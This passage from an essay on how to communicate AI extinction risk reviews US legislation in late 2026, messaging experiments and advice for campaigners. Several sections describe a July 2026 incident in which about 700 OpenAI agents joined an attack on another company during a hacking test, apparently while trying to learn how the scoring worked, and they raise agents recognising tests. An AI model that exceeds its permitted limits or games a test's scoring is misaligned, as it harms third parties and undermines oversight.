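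His administration has since taken steps that would seem unnecessary if the risk were a hoax. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a Senate bill requiring official approval before a company releases such a model would in effect make the administration's current practice law.

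Congress was slow at first. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported on 14 September that some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

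By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast their models improve. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. House Republicans hoped to pass a lighter bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. None had become law.

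Companies and funders mostly kept building while agreeing that the danger was real. OpenAI's leaders called for standards to keep people in control, and investors bought Anthropic's shares. Funding for campaigns against AI also grew. A new group called Irreplaceable followed the example of the 1980s nuclear freeze movement and began a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt development of the most advanced models.

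By late 2026 AI risk was no longer a fringe concern in American politics. Officials were arguing over remedies, and a well-known sceptic had written a long essay on the subject. Not long before, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* had described interviews in which 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety were asked whether they were frustrated that policymakers seemed to have stopped listening. Some commentators still rejected the subject without considering it. Talking Points Memo noticed critics, mostly left-leaning, reflexively saying that the companies were just trying to scare people, and thought this response too easy.

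Opponents who no longer dismiss AI risk can still delay or weaken efforts to address it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, those provisions would not take effect until July 2028, after the dates given by Amodei, Lifland and the AI Futures Project.

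## What communicators can do

People who warn about AI control their words, examples and messengers, but not their critics or how fast Congress acts. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments about AI messaging. For the others, communicators have to rely on studies of health campaigns and protest movements, or on the history of earlier warnings.

### Experiments on AI messages

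*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

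The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read the headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in a larger experiment three weeks later. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

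This is good evidence about individuals who have just read headlines, but it cannot show whether regulators with few staff or funders with fixed budgets neglect present harms when extinction is in the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves that question open, but cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can draw attention away from documented harms.

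Short written arguments seem to change few minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 65% kept their first estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3%. In an earlier round of 40 people, where each argument was followed by counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

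One of the eleven arguments was a decoy warning that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People's opinion of a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change their minds. Their own reports of a change are also a poor guide. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks.

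A longer discussion may do more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

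These people had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and their typical estimate was already ten times that of AI researchers. The study had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. After about an hour of discussion, newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Campaigners also need to know which messages will make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, by asking 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic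 groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced ranking shows which message people prefer, but the least popular message may still persuade some of them. The method also relies on people's judgement of what is compelling, which the music decoy showed to be unreliable. Respondents answered in October 2025, nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in late July and August, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script told the story of the break-in instead. Most participants had not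 heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and they stopped treating catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

Engagious does not report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the break-in may not explain all of the improvement. The result does fit the history of asteroid research, in which a comet's collision with Jupiter gave people a real event to think about.

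### Fear, uncertainty and radical allies

Frightening messages are persuasive on average, although campaigners often hear that they backfire unless they offer a way out. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people, on subjects such as cancer screening. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of those who did not.

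The frightening messages worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. They also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habit. Messages without this reassurance were weaker but did not backfire, so giving a frightened audience something effective to do is good advice but not necessary to avoid harm.

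Other reviews are less encouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* cites a 2013 analysis of six studies in which threats had a limited effect, and only when people felt able to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and finds mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

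Generalizing from health to AI is a stretch, because a smoker can stop smoking but a voter cannot make an AI system obey its makers. The closest equivalent to a vaccination is probably a single political act with a clear purpose, such as asking a representative to support a particular bill.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that they have no direct experiments on AI to support this. Tannenbaum and colleagues also cast doubt on the first explanation. It comes from terror management theory, which predicts that mentioning death will weaken some frightening messages and strengthen others, but their pooled studies supported none of the theory's predictions. The lack of personal experience seems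 a better explanation, since a concrete incident helped in the dial tests.

Communicators also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text containing an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range reduced it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant, and did not reduce trust in the people who wrote the report.

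Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. But according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges in earlier studies suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. All these figures described things that people could in principle count, unlike a future catastrophe.

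Moderates in any movement have to decide how to treat radical allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. They had 2,772 participants in total, far more than the small experiments on frightening climate messages that Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had run earlier. Participants read about one campaign group whose goals and tactics were either moderate or radical. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

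When the first group used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries in blood, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Radical goals alone did not consistently change support for the moderates. The radicals lost support, and in the animal rights experiment radical goals reduced their support about twice as much as radical tactics did. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession encourages people to contrast them. Outside the laboratory, opponents work hard to make all factions look alike.

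Yudkowsky and Soares pursue a radical goal, a worldwide halt to superhuman AI, through books and talks. If these results carry over, their advocacy neither helps nor hurts more moderate advocates much. Violence usually reduces support for those who use it and can reduce support for their aims, and the experiments give no reason to use it.

### Choices that communicators face

The table separates advice that rests on experiments from advice that rests on analogy with other subjects.

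| Choice | What the evidence favours | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or nearer harms first | Nearer harms when asking people to act, without hiding the worry about extinction | Message ranking and focus groups on AI; the part about openness is analogy |
| Probabilities or none | A range, with its source | Experiments on statistics; analogy for forecasts |
| Dates or conditions | Conditions that people can check | Analogy |
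| Insiders or outsiders | Real incidents that outsiders have investigated | Focus groups and an informal poll on AI |
| One party or both | Spokespeople and specific remedies for both | An experiment on climate; focus groups on AI |
| Correcting in public or in private | Private checks before an announcement, public corrections after it | Analogy |
| Film imagery | Admitting the resemblance, then describing a real case | Focus groups on AI, without a control |

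A campaigner who wants signatures should probably begin with jobs or children. The Engagious script also began with present problems, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and then to catastrophe, though Engagious did not compare this with any other order. Its participants supported measures such as compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against larger disasters, but they concede that it could produce only age limits. A voter who cares only about chatbots and children has little reason to support limits on how fast models improve, so someone eventually has to make the case about loss of control.

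Communicators take a risk when they invite people to rank AI against other dangers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which most Americans accepted. Those who rejected it most often said that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war may have encouraged people to rank the three.

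A bare probability conveys little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. The argument from expert opinion was also the least effective of those that AI Impacts tried. One reader suggested that it may have reassured participants, because the text quoted a figure of about 5% and half of them had started at 11% or more. Some scientists object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to answer the survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

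The experiments on statistics still favour giving a range over using vague words. Astronomers can calculate the odds behind a score on the Torino scale, whereas an AI forecaster is reporting a judgement and should say so. It also helps to state who made the estimate, what outcome it refers to and what period it covers.

Communicators can warn about AI risk without naming a year. Ehrlich's predicted famines show how a missed date can discredit a warning. A conditional warning, such as one about what could follow if AI systems design their successors with nobody checking the work, has no date to miss, and it also shows officials what to prevent. But critics such as John Mueller can fairly complain that they have no way to test it, so communicators should also state what signs would make the danger look greater or smaller. Forecasting groups should keep publishing dates, because readers can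 judge dated forecasts against what happens. They need to print the odds beside the date every time, since newspapers will often leave the odds out.

Judging by the dial tests, company leaders are poor messengers to conservatives, and most Americans distrust them. An employee who resigns has less reason to flatter the industry, but the experiments described here did not test one as a messenger. The Hugging Face break-in was persuasive, perhaps partly because it did not depend on anyone's opinion. Both the company and an outside investigator described it, and communicators can look for other incidents described by both.

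Climate change shows the danger of leaving a subject to one party, and Merkley and Stecula's experiment supports the view that party cues can create doubt. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that conservatives complain of ideological bias in chatbots, while liberals worry about the political ties of Silicon Valley executives. In the dial tests, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures better than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals wondered whether companies would obey the rules and whether the government could enforce them. A bill with specific duties and sponsors from both parties answers more of these worries than a general call to regulate.

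Opponents will also supply cues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI. Engagious did not report testing the word "doomer", so advice on how to answer it is guesswork. The label would probably be harder to apply to a spokesperson whom conservatives already trust.

Communicators can best handle mistakes by following astronomers, who briefly check a threatening orbit among themselves before announcing it. Someone who finds alarming behaviour in an AI model could likewise ask an outside group to repeat the test within days. Errors in public claims should be corrected publicly, because opponents will find them anyway. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson's milder forecast of a "nuclear autumn" was mistaken for a retraction of nuclear winter, so a correction should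 state how much danger remains in the same sentence as the new figure.

The August dial-test script acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" look of AI risk. Participants named *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*, yet they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help people imagine a loss of control, but leave many thinking it belongs with superhero villains. It seems better for communicators to admit the resemblance in one sentence and then describe a real incident than to pretend that nobody will think of the film. Engagious tested a script and not pictures, so its results don't show whether editors should drop robot illustrations.

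### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose a campaigner writes, "AI is already out of control and will soon kill us all." A reader cannot tell what is out of control, how it would kill anyone, when "soon" is, or what would count against the claim. To dismiss the claim, a sceptic needs only to point out that most AI systems follow instructions.

The first repair is to name a mechanism, which here is that companies are building agents they can't reliably keep within limits. The evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, including METR's finding about what the agents were trying to do. Leaving that out would make the story more frightening, but a critic would soon supply it. For the uncertainty, the campaigner can use the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares give the mean for the same question as 16.2%, so a minority of researchers must have given much higher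 figures. The last repair is to say what would show the warning to be wrong. The result might read:

> AI companies are building agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and they cannot yet make sure these agents stay within their limits. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company. Nobody died, and outside investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The worry is that far more capable agents could ignore their limits while pursuing goals that people cannot correct in time. Nobody can calculate the chance of that. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and a few gave a far higher chance. The worry would be mistaken if agents kept to their limits more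 reliably as they became more capable. Outside testers could check this with each new model, using tests that the agents cannot recognise as tests.

The new version gives no year, but people can check it against each new model, so nobody can postpone the test indefinitely. If several generations of agents passed such tests, the campaigner would have to admit the claim was wrong.

This version is about 15 times as long as the original and will probably alarm fewer people. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beside its arguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The benefit should come later, when a reader checks the claim or hears a critic attack it, and the experiments on AI messages did not follow people for that long. If there is room for only one sentence, the first sentence of the rewritten version can stand alone.

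### The case for bluntness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for plain speech and put their conclusion in the title of their book. Much of the experimental evidence supports them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, and in the 27-country study of climate messages the word "crisis" did no harm. Extinction headlines made people take a catastrophe somewhat more seriously. People who hedge also tend to use vague words, which reduced trust more than a numerical range did in the experiments on statistics.

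Understatement can also damage credibility. Suppose a researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% tells a newspaper that AI raises "some long-term questions". Readers will reasonably conclude that she thinks the chance is tiny. If a colleague later publishes her real estimate, readers will wonder what else she has hidden. The astronomer Andrea Milani faced claims of a cover-up even though he had hidden nothing.

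Campaigners who talk about jobs while privately worrying about extinction run the same risk. Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use nearer harms to win rules against catastrophe, so any opponent can read it. Commentators such as David Strom already suspect somebody has orchestrated the alarm. A campaigner who mentions extinction at the start and then explains why she is talking about jobs today leaves critics no hidden motive to expose.

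Those who expect the danger within a few years have a further reason to be blunt. If the important decisions fall in 2027 or 2028, it makes little sense to be cautious now to preserve credibility for 2035. However, this argument is only as strong as the forecast behind it, and Ehrlich could have made it in 1968, when he too believed that there was no time left.

The evidence that bluntness works also comes mostly from the general public. In the Harvard study, people who already knew the subject well changed their minds less than newcomers, and the few self-described experts who did change their minds became less worried. Ten experts are too few to show much, but scientists in neighbouring fields strongly influence whether a concern counts as fringe. Muehlhauser thought Drexler's followers had harmed their cause by appealing to the public before they had done enough technical work.

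Speaking plainly does not require certainty, though. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a condition and no date, so the passage of time alone cannot refute it. But it allows only one outcome, and a reader who doubts one step of the argument, as Marcus doubted the account of how a machine would kill everyone, has a reason to distrust the rest. The researcher with the private estimate of 20% could tell the newspaper that she thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, that many of her colleagues think the chance is much lower, and that she would still stop building AI.
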